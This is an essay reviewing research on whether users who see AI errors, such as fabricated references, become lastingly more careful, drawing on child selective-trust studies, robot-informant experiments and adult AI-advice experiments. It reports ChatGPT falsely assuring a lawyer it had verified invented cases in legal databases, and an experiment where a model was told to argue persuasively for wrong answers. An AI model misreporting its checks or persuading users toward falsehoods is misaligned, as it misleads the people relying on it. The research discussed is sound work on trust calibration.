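# Does exposure to unreliable AI build lasting epistemic vigilance in users?

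## What is epistemic vigilance, and what would count as its lasting?

Epistemic vigilance is the set of capacities people use to avoid being misinformed, whether by accident or on purpose. Psychologists and philosophers developed the idea for human communication, and some now apply it to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write fluently but are sometimes wrong. Users see some of these errors, but developers often replace the models behind the chatbots, usually with more accurate ones, so part of what users know about AI errors is about models that have since been replaced.

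A student might ask a model for papers on sleep and memory and get a reference that names a real researcher and a real journal, but find that the paper doesn't exist. Once the developer withdraws that model and she switches to a newer one, knowing that the old model was bad at references no longer helps her, and the broader lesson that AI is bad at references may no longer be true. A more useful lesson would be that a reference can look right and still be invented, that the odds of this depend on the model and the task, and that looking one up takes a minute.

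Newer models still fabricate references. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) cites a check of research proposals that a frontier model drafted without grounding in the literature, in which 44.5% of the references were fabricated. The student can infer little from that figure about a model that searches the literature as it writes, which is part of her difficulty.

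### Watching the source and watching the content

The standard account of epistemic vigilance is *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010). It argues that people gain a lot from what others tell them, but others sometimes have reasons to mislead, so communication could hardly have stayed worthwhile unless listeners had some defence. This defence need not feel like suspicion. The paper compares it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide but still watch where others are going, mostly without noticing, and look harder when somebody lurches. Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust and is the opposite only of blind trust.

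Older research seemed to show that people believe first and examine later. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave participants made-up facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran similar experiments with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. If that reading is right, people are vigilant when an error would matter to them, and the student may be careful with a reference for her thesis and careless with one she looks at out of curiosity.

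Vigilance has two targets. Towards the source, the listener asks whether the speaker is competent and whether the speaker is benevolent, meaning willing to share what they know. Good answers to both are specific. Joan may be a fine guide to Japanese prints, in one of the paper's examples, and a worse one when she is selling a print herself. But it takes effort to keep such fine-grained accounts, and people often settle for a general impression of someone as reliable or not. (Even three-year-olds tend to prefer informants who have been accurate.)

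Vigilance towards the content means checking whether a claim fits with what the listener already believes. Sperber and colleagues argue that this check takes little effort, because understanding a sentence already calls up the relevant background beliefs. If Lucy says that Gil is 22, but you thought he was a doctor and know that medical training takes years, you have to revise either your belief about Gil or your confidence in Lucy.

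An invented reference passes the second kind of check fairly easily, because the title is plausible, the author works in the field, and nothing conflicts with what the student believes. She has to rely on what she has learned about the source or on searching the library catalogue. What she has learned about the source may no longer apply if the model changes.

Another reason for caution in applying this account to AI is that Sperber and colleagues think deception is the main risk in human communication. Other people are generally mistaken no more often than we are, so incompetence alone might not have made vigilance indispensable. The student's trouble with her model seems to come from the model's incompetence, and it is an open question whether a defence built largely against liars works as well against a source that is merely wrong now and then.

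### Trust, reliance and checking

Trust, reliance and checking are distinct, though people conflate them in everyday speech. Trust is the attitude that a source will give correct or useful answers, and researchers usually measure it by asking people for a rating. Reliance is acting on an answer, regardless of how much trust the person reports. Checking is comparing the answer with independent information before using it.

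How much people say they trust a chatbot often doesn't match how much they check its output. A student may say in a survey that she hardly trusts chatbots, then paste in a reference list from one without checking it. Her supervisor may rate the same chatbot highly but look up every reference out of habit.

The check must also be independent of the source in doubt. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had doubted the cases and tried to check them, but he did so by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, as Magnus recounts in *On trusting chatbots* (2025). ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting.

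A fall in trust ratings after people see errors shows a change of attitude, but that change may never lead them to check the AI's references, so it is not yet vigilance. It is also unclear what people are rating. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, argue that "trust in AI" is not a single thing and varies with the system, the person and the context. A low score for "AI" could reflect people's experience of the old model, their experience of the new one, or a news story.

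Kubsch adds a problem that rewording a survey can't fix. People who fail to question a claim don't notice the lapse, so they can't report it on a questionnaire about their habits. Tests that ask people to evaluate an answer have a different problem, because they prompt people to be critical and ordinary use doesn't. The best evidence of vigilance is therefore what people look up without being asked.

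### The dispute over trusting machines

Some philosophers would object to the word "trust" here. The objection goes back to Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance, which Nguyen summarises in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. On Baier's view, we can rely on objects but not trust them. Suppose a teacher uses a colleague as a clock because he walks past her door at five to noon every day. She is only relying on him, so if he fails to appear one day she is disappointed but has no complaint against him. If he had promised to knock, she would be trusting him and could feel betrayed.

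*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this to AI. Ryan argues that trusting someone means having confidence in them, believing they are competent, being vulnerable to their actions, being open to betrayal by them, and believing they are motivated by goodwill or a commitment. AI can meet the first three conditions but not the last two, because it has no feelings and cannot bear responsibility, so what people call trust in AI is a form of reliance. Ryan also thinks that calling this trust does harm, because it draws responsibility away from the people who build and deploy the systems.

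The other camp uses a less demanding notion of trust. Nguyen points out that climbers speak of trusting a rope and walkers of trusting the ground, and argues that they mean they have stopped asking whether it will hold. Durán and Pozzi's (2025) survey of the field, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describes a similar proposal by Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, that trusting an AI means relying on it without monitoring it. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, observes that accounts which reserve trust for agents also limit our ability to distrust anything else, yet distrust of AI seems both common and intelligible. The debate continues, which Ferrario (2025) calls "somewhat disheartening."

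Ryan is probably right that nobody should expect goodwill from a chatbot, but very little of the present question depends on settling that disagreement with Nguyen. If the student doesn't look up her references, Ryan can describe her as relying without monitoring and Nguyen can describe her as trusting, but the invented paper ends up in her thesis either way. Whether her earlier bad experience makes her look them up is a question about her conduct, whichever description we use.

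*Caveat Usor*, a short 2023 conference abstract, tries to combine the two ideas. It accepts Nguyen's kind of trust in AI and adds vigilance as a safeguard. It defines vigilance as a disposition to suspend the unquestioning attitude when signs of malfunction appear, and expressly excludes an active search for such signs as incompatible with trust. This may be enough for some errors, but an invented reference usually gives no sign until somebody looks it up. Useful vigilance towards AI therefore has to include some checking even when nothing in the answer seems wrong.

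### Telling wrong answers from right ones

More doubt can make a user's judgments worse. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. One user rejects 8 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones. Another also rejects 8 of the wrong answers, but rejects 60 of the right ones. If we counted only the errors caught, the two users would score the same. But the first has judged 93 answers correctly and the second only 38, while a person who accepted everything would get 90. Wrong answers also make up a larger share of what the second user accepts (2 of 32, or about 6%) than of what the first accepts (2 of 87, or about 2%).

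The first user has discernment: she tells the source's correct answers from its wrong ones. The second has mostly general suspicion. Kubsch describes the difference with two quantities from signal detection theory, the mathematics of picking out a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person separates sound output from unsound. The criterion is where the person sets the bar for accepting anything at all. The usual measure of sensitivity is

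d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of wrong answers that the person rejects, F is the share of right answers that the person rejects, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Both users have H = 0.80. For the first, F is 5/90 and d′ comes to about 2.4. For the second, F is 60/90 and d′ is about 0.4, not far above the zero that blind guessing would earn. Somebody who rejected 80 answers at random would on average catch the same 8 errors and lose 72 right answers.

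Seeing errors could change the student's sensitivity or her criterion. She may learn where her model tends to go wrong, for instance on obscure topics, which would raise her sensitivity. Or she may come to trust AI less in general, which would shift only her criterion. A study that reports lower acceptance of wrong answers, but not how acceptance of right answers changed, cannot show which of these happened.

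A user can also get good results without being vigilant. Kubsch imagines a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time, and who accepts the correct explanation only because it sounds authoritative. She would have accepted a wrong explanation for the same reason. This problem grows as models improve. If a later model gets 2 of 100 answers wrong, a user who accepts them all is still right 98 times, and only her response to the two errors shows that she isn't vigilant.

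### When the successor arrives

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a source matches the source's accuracy. Suppose the student's old model invented 20 in every 100 references, and she came to look up every reference it gave. The new model invents 2 in 100. Four outcomes are possible.

Her wariness may carry over, so that in the first weeks she still looks up every reference. It may adjust to the new accuracy, so that once she has found nearly every reference to be real, she looks up only the ones that will go into the thesis. It may give way to overtrust. She then stops checking, and a thesis with 150 of the model's references will cite about 3 papers that do not exist. Or it may persist as unwarranted distrust, and she refuses the model's references even after a long run of them has proved sound.

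The same behavior can be classified differently at different times. Looking everything up is sensible in the first week, when she knows almost nothing about the new model, but could be wasted effort a year later. To classify her, an observer also needs to know how accurate the new model is on her kind of task. Kubsch would judge her more leniently, by the evidence she has rather than by the system's true reliability, which no user sees. The two standards differ most just after a model is replaced, when she has the least evidence.

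That evidence is also easy to misread. A user who puts the old question to the new model may find that it no longer cites the invented paper. Magnus warns that when a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or its developers may have fixed only that answer. A good record on a neighbouring topic is weak evidence too. In Magnus's 2023 trials, ChatGPT could give a decent account of the argument from inductive risk, a topic in the philosophy of science, and then go badly wrong on the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. One answer credited the thesis to Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although Rudner and Douglas are in its name. That model is now several generations old, but the warning applies to any source whose reliability is uneven.

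For the student's bad experience to do her any good with the new model, several things have to hold.

1. She noticed the errors. An invented reference that she never looked up taught her nothing, or taught her that the model was fine.
2. She retained the lesson, through weeks or months in which most answers were right.
3. She applies it to systems other than the one that misled her, including products from other companies.
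4. The lesson survives replacement. This asks more than the previous condition, because a successor arrives with a reason to relax: people expect it to be better, and it often is.
5. It shows in what she checks. A low opinion of AI that never sends her to the catalogue protects nobody.

A failure at any point is enough to lose the benefit. Showing that the experience caused what she does now would also require comparing her with someone who never saw the old model fail, since some people look up their references anyway.

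## How do children and adults learn whom to trust from observed errors?

The student who caught an invented reference then had to decide how much to trust the source's next answer. Psychologists have put preschool children in the same position since the early 2000s. Children suit this question because an experimenter can introduce them to strangers and control nearly everything they know about those strangers. The results show fairly clearly that young children notice and remember who was wrong, but show less clearly how children and adults treat a source that has improved.

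### The two-speaker experiment

In the usual experiment, a child of three or four watches films in which a man shows two women a familiar object, such as a spoon, and asks each to name it. One calls it a spoon and the other calls it a duck. After three or four familiar objects, the man brings out objects the child has no name for, such as a sprinkler attachment. The experimenter asks the child which woman she would like to ask for the name. The women then give different made-up names, and the experimenter asks the child which one she thinks is right. A child who favours the more accurate woman is showing selective trust.

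Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, reported that three- and four-year-olds who could say which speaker had been reliable went on to prefer that speaker's names for new objects. Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, found this preference in four-year-olds but not in three-year-olds.

Real speakers are seldom wrong every time. In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) therefore varied how many of four familiar objects each woman named correctly, in two experiments with 98 children in total. The table shows the percentage of trials on which children accepted the new name from the more accurate woman. Guessing would produce 50%.

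| Accuracy of the two women | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% (first experiment) | 50% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% (second experiment) | 55% | 69% |
| 75% and 25% | 51% | 62% |

The three-year-olds did better than chance only when one of the women had made no mistakes. They seem to have treated a single error as disqualifying. When the experimenter asked which woman was not very good at answering, some children objected that neither was good. The four-year-olds beat chance in every condition, so they must have kept some sort of tally.

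The four-year-olds' tally was rough, though. When the women were 75% and 25% accurate and the children had to choose whom to ask, they picked the better one only 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The student's two models are much harder to tell apart. The old one invents 20 references in 100, so the chance that four in a row are all real is about 41% (0.8⁴). For the new one, which invents 2 in 100, the chance is about 92%. Four answers will often be too few for her to tell the models apart, however closely she pays attention.

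Pasquini and colleagues could not tell whether four-year-olds count errors or judge the proportion of answers that are wrong. The two methods can lead a frequent AI user to opposite conclusions. Suppose the student took 50 references from the old model and has since taken 1,000 from the new one. She will have seen about 10 invented references from the old model and about 20 from the new. If she counts errors, she will think the new model is worse, although it invents references only a tenth as often.

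A more basic reason for caution about these results is that a child who prefers the accurate woman always has two women to choose from. *Preschoolers continually adjust their epistemic trust based on an informant's ongoing accuracy* (Ronfard and Lane, 2018) reviews earlier work in which three- and four-year-olds heard from only one speaker and tended to keep following her even after she had been wrong several times in a row. Preferring a better source is evidently easier than doubting the only one available. Someone using a single chatbot is usually in the harder position, with no second speaker to contradict it.

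### Does the preference last?

In most of these experiments, children choose whom to trust within minutes of seeing the errors. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Preschoolers continue to trust a more accurate informant 1 week after exposure*, tested whether the preference lasts longer. They showed 44 children about two minutes of film in which one woman named four objects correctly and the other named all four incorrectly. The children then chose between new names offered by the two women immediately, a day later and a week later, with no further evidence about who was accurate.

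Across all the questions, three-year-olds favoured the accurate woman 79% of the time at first, 73% the next day and 68% after a week. The four-year-olds went from 88% to 80% to 78%. The preference weakened a little, but both age groups still favoured her well above chance after a week.

Each session had also included direct questions about which woman was better at naming things, which may have helped the children remember. Corriveau and Harris therefore repeated the experiment with 42 other children and saved those questions for the end. After four days there was almost no decline. After a week the three-year-olds fell from 76% to 69% and the four-year-olds from 85% to 77%, much as in the first experiment.

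If two minutes of errors can still guide a three-year-old's choices a week later, forgetting is probably not the main threat to an adult's wariness of AI. But the children didn't meet either woman during the week, so they only had to remember. The student may get forty good answers from her chatbot in a week, and each one is evidence that she doesn't need to be careful.

In the first experiment, children who answered all the direct questions correctly at the first session were more selective at every session. Putting the lesson into words may help people remember it, but it is equally possible that attentive children do better on both measures. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

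### When the informant starts getting things right

Ronfard and Lane's own experiment is closer to the student's situation because it had one informant, whose record of accuracy changed as the children watched. The researchers tested 120 children aged four to seven. In each of four rounds, a woman on video looked into two cups and said which one held a sticker. The child chose a cup and then saw what was in both. The woman was wrong once, in the first, second or third round depending on the child, and right in the other three rounds.

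Before they knew anything about her, most children chose the cup she named. If she was wrong in the first round, they followed her less often than chance in the next. After one right answer and one wrong answer, they followed her at about chance. After two right and one wrong, they followed her about as often as they had at the start, and the timing of her mistake made no reliable difference.

Ronfard and Lane think the most likely explanation is that children use all the evidence they have, in a roughly statistical way. They conclude that children do not simply count errors, because children in the last round treated the informant very differently from children who had just watched her fail in the first round, though both groups had seen exactly one error. They also conclude that children do not track only the proportion of errors, because children trusted her more after two correct answers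 out of two than before she had given any.

Laplace's rule of succession, one of the simplest rules of this kind, shows what that could mean. It estimates the chance that the next answer will be right as

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of answers so far and k is the number that were right. After one wrong answer the rule gives 33%, and the children fell below chance. After one right and one wrong it gives 50%, and they were at chance. After two right and one wrong it gives 60%, and they were above it. The rule misses on the opening round, for which it gives 50%, because the children began with more trust than that. Otherwise it does surprisingly well for a formula that nobody fitted to the data.

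The children's recovered trust was fairly well calibrated. With two cups and one sticker, the best policy is to follow anybody who is right more than half the time, and by the last round the woman was. The children could not look in the cups before choosing, so the game measures only their reliance on her. A child who could have looked might well have kept looking even after regaining trust in the woman.

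Ronfard and Lane ask whether children's trust would return as quickly after several errors in a row, or after an error that made the child lose something, but the answer remains unknown. Losing one sticker is less serious than citing an invented paper in a thesis.

### Do children accept excuses?

Nurmsoo and Robinson (2009), in *Identifying unreliable informants*, tested whether children excuse a speaker who has a good reason for being wrong. They showed 123 children aged three to five a film in which one speaker named objects correctly and the other made mistakes, such as calling a cup a dog. The inaccurate speaker could see the objects in the film shown to half the children, but was blindfolded with a scarf in the film shown to the rest. The experimenter pointed out that the scarf blocked the speaker's view, and later that it had come off before the new objects appeared. If the children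 accepted the excuse, they had no reason to distrust the speaker because of the earlier mistakes.

The children seem to have held the mistakes against the speaker even when a blindfold explained them. For two new objects, the four- and five-year-olds accepted the accurate speaker's name an average of 1.54 times when the other speaker had been able to see, and 1.33 times when the other had worn the blindfold. The younger children averaged 1.31 and 1.09. Neither difference was statistically significant. Yet the older children understood the excuse, since three-quarters of those who gave a reason for the errors mentioned the blindfold or said the speaker couldn't see.

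Both differences lean towards forgiveness, and with 24 to 32 children in each group the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The children also had a safe option, because the other speaker had never been wrong. Nurmsoo and Robinson removed that option in a second experiment with 148 children aged three to seven, in which both speakers had misnamed everything but only one had an excuse, a blindfold. No age group preferred the speaker with the excuse, although 82% of the oldest children cited the blindfold when the experimenter asked about the errors. In a third experiment, 28 children first saw that both speakers were accurate when they could see, and these children showed no preference either.

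In Robinson and Nurmsoo (2009), *When do children learn from unreliable speakers?*, children did take the reason for a speaker's mistakes into account. The study had 97 children aged three to five work with a puppet to identify a hidden object. The puppet had made earlier mistakes, either because of false beliefs or despite having all the information he needed. The results may differ because these children were working with a partner, while the other children were judging strangers on film, but the designs differ in too many ways to be sure.

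In Ronfard and Lane's sticker game, half of the children heard the woman apologize and say she had made a mistake. These children were more likely than the others to believe that the error was an accident, but they were no more willing to follow her afterwards. Telling users that a chatbot now runs on a new model might be a stronger excuse, since it gives them a reason to think that the cause of the old errors is gone.

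### Competence or mere association?

Children who can explain a speaker's error but still distrust the speaker because of it may have concluded that the speaker doesn't know the names of things. Or they may have learned to associate that speaker with wrong answers, without any view about why. Nurmsoo and Robinson illustrate the second possibility with an example from earlier researchers. Someone who hears two speaking clocks, one of which keeps giving the wrong time, can learn to distrust that clock without thinking about how it works.

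The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has proposed an even simpler account, in which selective trust requires no judgment about anyone's competence. A speaker's words match what the child sees when she calls a ball a ball, but not when she calls it a dog. The child therefore starts paying more attention to the accurate speaker, and that attention alone explains why the child later learns new words from her.

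In *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020) had 42 five-year-olds watch two women disagree about which of two unfamiliar objects was a "Mido". Only afterwards did the children learn that one woman named familiar things correctly and the other called a baby a car. Because the new word came first, the children could not have paid more attention to the reliable woman while learning it. Even so, 29 children chose the object she had labelled, 8 chose the other, and 5 chose both or neither. When the researchers asked why, 16 of those 29 referred to how reliable the women had been.

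The children then chose again from pictures of the objects alone, and 31 of 40 picked the reliable woman's object. This second test may add little, because children who chose an object both times always chose the same one and may just have been repeating their first choice. The reasons they gave are better evidence. A difference in attention doesn't fully explain why a five-year-old would say she chose an object because that lady gets the names right.

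Other findings favour the simpler account, at least for younger children. Pasquini and colleagues gave their first group a false-belief task, in which children had to recognise that someone who hasn't looked inside a crayon box filled with candles will expect crayons. Success on this task did not predict selective trust after accounting for age. Children who failed every question about the box still preferred the accurate speaker when the contrast between speakers was strong. In the sticker game, children's ratings of how nice and how smart the woman was fell after her error and then recovered, but these ratings did not explain whether children followed her just after the error.

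Both accounts are probably partly right. By five, many children can reason about competence, but much selective trust could work without that reasoning, and adults may well skip it when they are busy. The two kinds of learning should hold up differently when the student's model changes. If she has only attached a bad feeling to a product's name, the feeling may last until the name changes, regardless of the model's accuracy. But she can ask whether the next model fills gaps with plausible inventions if she has understood that this one did.

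### Robots and computers

Nearly all the informants so far have been people, but children treat machines in broadly the same way. Danovitch and Alzahabi reported in 2013 that children show selective trust in computers, and later researchers have studied robots, mostly a small humanoid called NAO.

Li Xiaoqian and Yow Wei Quin, of the Singapore University of Technology and Design, gave children aged three to five a single informant, either the robot NAO or a woman who copied its movements. Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* summarises the results. Children accepted new words from a robot or a person who had named familiar things correctly. When the informant had been wrong, children older than about four and a half tended to reject its new words, whether it was a robot or a human. Younger children were more willing to keep learning from an inaccurate woman than from an inaccurate robot.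 This is some evidence that small children do not give machines special authority, though children who had grown up talking to chatbots might respond differently.

*Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020) examined how children gain, lose and regain trust in a partner. In the study, 94 Italian children aged three to nine guessed which of two boxes hid a doll after hearing a guess from either a human or the robot NAO. The partner guessed correctly until the child had agreed three times in a row, then incorrectly until the child had disagreed three times in a row, and then correctly again. Each phase lasted at most ten rounds. Overall, whether the partner was a human or a robot made no substantial difference. Three-year-olds leaned towards the human and seven-year-olds towards the robot, but these were only trends.

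In the most informative of these studies for this question, *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024), 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults played a word-guessing game online with the robot NAO or a young woman. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three made-up names for an unfamiliar object. The player then chose a name and learned whether their own choice and the partner's suggestion were right. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. In those wrong rounds, players scored whenever they rejected the partner's suggestion, whichever of the other two names they picked.

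In the first round, about 61% of children and 81% of adults took the partner's suggestion, with hardly any difference between robot and human partners. Trust changed little after one error. In the next round, 57% to 68% of children and 75% to 96% of adults still followed the partner, depending on the version of the game. After a second error, trust fell sharply in both groups. By the last round, after three consecutive errors, 18% to 25% of children and 32% to 46% of adults still followed the partner in most versions of the game.

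Flanagan and colleagues compared each player's trust before and after the errors began. Trust fell most among children aged six and seven, by an average of 45 percentage points, compared with 33 among adults. The drop among four- and five-year-olds was between the two and did not differ reliably from either. *Children's and adults' trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants* (Ronfard and Lane, 2019) similarly found that adults were slower than children aged four to seven to lose trust in an inaccurate human informant.

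Adults' choice to keep following the partner is partly defensible. Before the last round, the partner had been right four times out of seven, or 57%, while a random choice among three names succeeds a third of the time. Adults who averaged over the whole game therefore had good reason to follow, though those who noticed that the partner had become less accurate had good reason to stop. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that adults have learned from long experience that people and devices are inconsistent, and so give less weight to a short run of errors. This is sensible when accuracy varies at random, but it works badly when a source has changed permanently, as may happen whenever a developer replaces one model with another.

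The partner's reaction after each error varied between players. Some partners admitted a mistake, some also apologized, and some announced, "ha ha I told you the wrong one". Children were quicker to drop a partner who had misled them on purpose. Adults' choices did not reflect this distinction, although they did attribute bad intentions to that partner when questioned. After two deliberate errors, 54% of the adults playing with the woman still took her suggestion.

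Boredom may explain some of that. The adults played alone through an online research platform, while an experimenter sat with each child over a video call, and Flanagan and colleagues acknowledge that the adults may have been less engaged. They also describe their round-by-round analyses as exploratory. The finding that older children forgave an apologetic robot more than an apologetic woman should be treated with particular caution, because each version of the game had only 28 children and the estimate is very imprecise.

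What children are told about a machine also affects their trust in it, even before it makes any errors. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed children aged six to nine several NAO robots that differed only in colour and in how the experimenter described them. For factual questions, children preferred a robot described as able to understand and remember things to one described as able to feel emotions or get hungry. A user's initial trust in a chatbot may likewise depend partly on its advertising, and the chatbot's errors then have to overcome that trust.

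### Adults and their advisors

Research on how adults treat human advisors mostly uses another design, the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the judge, first makes an estimate, such as the year in which a bridge opened. She then sees an advisor's estimate and gives a final answer. Researchers measure how far she moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

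If a judge first answers 1900, hears an advisor say 1920 and settles on 1906, her weight on the advice is 6/20, or 0.3. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. By comparing weights over many questions with different advisors, researchers can test whether judges move less toward the advice of someone who has been wrong.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) used this kind of task to study how advisors gain and lose a reputation. Participants generally gave their own opinions more weight than the advice, which the paper calls egocentric discounting. They also learned quickly which advisors were good, but a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain. If the same holds for AI, we would expect early errors to lower users' trust in a model more than an equal number of early successes would raise it, and users to stay wary well after the errors stop.

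That seems at odds with the word-guessing game, in which adults were so slow to give up on a failing partner. One possible explanation is that a judge has her own opinion, so bad advice often looks odd to her before she learns the answer, and she can fall back on that opinion if she rejects the advice. Players in the word game had no opinion about whether a strange object was a lorp or a blap, so they could only guess if they rejected their partner's word. When the student asks for papers on an unfamiliar topic, her position is much closer to that of the players, and she will probably be slower to give up on a source than the research on advice would suggest. Direct evidence is needed to establish whether adults go along with language models that are plainly wrong.

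### What these experiments leave out

Children in the two-speaker experiment can spot errors easily because they already know that a spoon isn't a duck. In the sticker and word games, somebody reveals the answer after every round. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026) point out in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* that tracking a source's accuracy requires both a record of its claims and independent knowledge of the truth, and that a learner new to a subject has neither.

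They suspected that children then rely instead on how much a speaker tells them. In one experiment, with 225 children aged about four to eleven, one puppet said that "a dibleur is a dibleur", which is certainly true, and another said that a dibleur is a bird, which might be false. Children preferred the second puppet, and switched to the first only when the second said obviously wrong things. In another experiment, children thought speakers who gave more information knew more.

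Taking detail as a sign of knowledge is reasonable among people who are mostly trying to be helpful, since it takes some knowledge to be specific. But a more specific claim also has more ways to be wrong, as Bernard and colleagues explain. A reference invented by a model includes an author, a journal, a year and page numbers, so anybody with this habit will find it more convincing than an honest reply that the model has no such paper to cite.

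The informants in these experiments also stay the same. Corriveau and Harris's children met the same two women a week later. The woman with the stickers improved, and the NAO robot regained children's trust after letting them down, but neither was replaced. In the word game, the partner only got worse. None of these children or adults met a newcomer who replaced a failed informant in the same job and did it better.

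An easily arranged experiment could test whether a child's distrust of an inaccurate speaker carries over to a more accurate replacement. On the first day, the child would hear a woman in a yellow shirt misname objects. The next day, a different woman would arrive in a yellow shirt, and the experimenter would say that she has taken over and knows more. This woman would name 19 out of 20 objects correctly. The experimenter could then measure whether the child starts out wary, how many correct names it takes for the child to become less wary, and whether the child still notices an error. The experiment would need many trials, because a speaker this accurate would name four objects without a mistake about 81% of the time.

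## Do users notice AI errors well enough to learn from them?

Children in the sticker game saw inside both cups after every round, so they always found out whether the woman had been right. A student using a chatbot usually doesn't find out whether its answer was right, and errors she doesn't notice can't make her more careful.

Recent experiments with adults suggest that AI users miss many errors when nobody points them out, and that seeing an error often changes their behavior less than one might expect.

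### Advice with and without the right answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people adjust to an AI assistant's accuracy. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size is smoother. They rated their confidence in each answer, then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each, and answered again after each conversation.

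The advisor was a language model, except that some participants in the fourth experiment talked to another person. The researchers told the model to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, whether or not it was right. Depending on the group, the advisor was right in all of the first four conversations, half of them or none. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to the advisor's answer. Some participants received ground-truth feedback (the correct answer after each conversation), and others received none.

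The table shows the percentage of participants who switched to the AI's answer after the fifth conversation. Only the first two experiments used all three kinds of assistant.

| Experiment | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Right half the time before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not included | 21% |
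| 3 | No | 38% | not included | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not included |

In the second experiment, four wrong answers in a row made no difference to people who got no feedback. Feedback helped in the first experiment, but 61% still switched to the assistant's answer even though they knew it had been wrong every time. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because the fifth question in both experiments was one the participant felt very unsure about.

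The third experiment made it harder for the assistant to persuade participants. The researchers randomly assigned who received feedback, and for the fifth question they used the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer on this question. Without feedback, the assistant that had never been right before still persuaded 48% of participants. The one that had always been right persuaded 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

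With feedback, the figures were 67% and 21%, which Jones and colleagues describe as people learning to trust helpful models more than unhelpful ones. They did learn this, but the 67% were people who gave up a correct answer they were nearly sure of, partly because the assistant had a good track record. Knowing how accurate it had been did not enable them to tell when it was wrong. The first experiment suggests the same. On the fifth question, the assistant persuaded 82% of participants when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could easily be chance. Feedback seems to have changed how willing people were to accept the assistant's answers in general, with little sign that they got better at telling true answers from false ones.

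Participants also trusted the assistant before they had any evidence about it. In the fourth experiment, 83% of those who disagreed with the AI on the first question switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human advisor. Most of the AI's first answers were correct, which may explain part of this, but 74% switched even in the group whose assistant was right only half the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. If so, users who never notice an error have little reason to become more careful.

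People did resist some bad arguments, though. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant argued for an answer that differed from theirs, participants without feedback accepted 81% of the true answers but only 48% of the false ones. Yet those who had resisted false answers were no warier of the assistant by the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. The student may do the same when she deletes an odd sentence from a chatbot's summary without thinking any less of the chatbot.

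This resistance also depended on people already feeling sure of their own answer. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when people were 90% confident, a true answer from the AI was 17 percentage points more likely to persuade them than a false one. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, where they are least able to recognise an error.

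Yaniv and Kleinberger's judges could sometimes recognise good advisors without feedback, perhaps because a date that is centuries off looks wrong to anyone who roughly knows the period. A choice between two answers offers fewer such clues, and a language model can give a convincing reason for either.

The experiments probably understate what a motivated user can do. Participants earned nothing for correct answers and were not allowed to consult other sources. The student can get feedback by searching the library catalogue, but she has to decide to do so, and many of the questions people ask AI can't be checked so easily. Somebody who takes career advice from a chatbot may wait years for the result and never learn whether the advice caused it.

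### When people do see the errors

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, designed their experiment so that participants did not have to spot the AI's errors themselves. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and participants saw a summary of the results afterwards. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded. The bidding rules gave them an incentive to bid exactly what they thought this chance was worth.

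Participants bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. To somebody who was indifferent to risk and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. Bids fell by about 6 cents between the best and worst records, a small response compared with the 20-cent fall in value.

The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted they could do it well. It also gives no sign of overtrust, since the average bid was below the tool's value at every error rate, and furthest below when the tool was most accurate. People who react weakly to errors may also react weakly to success.

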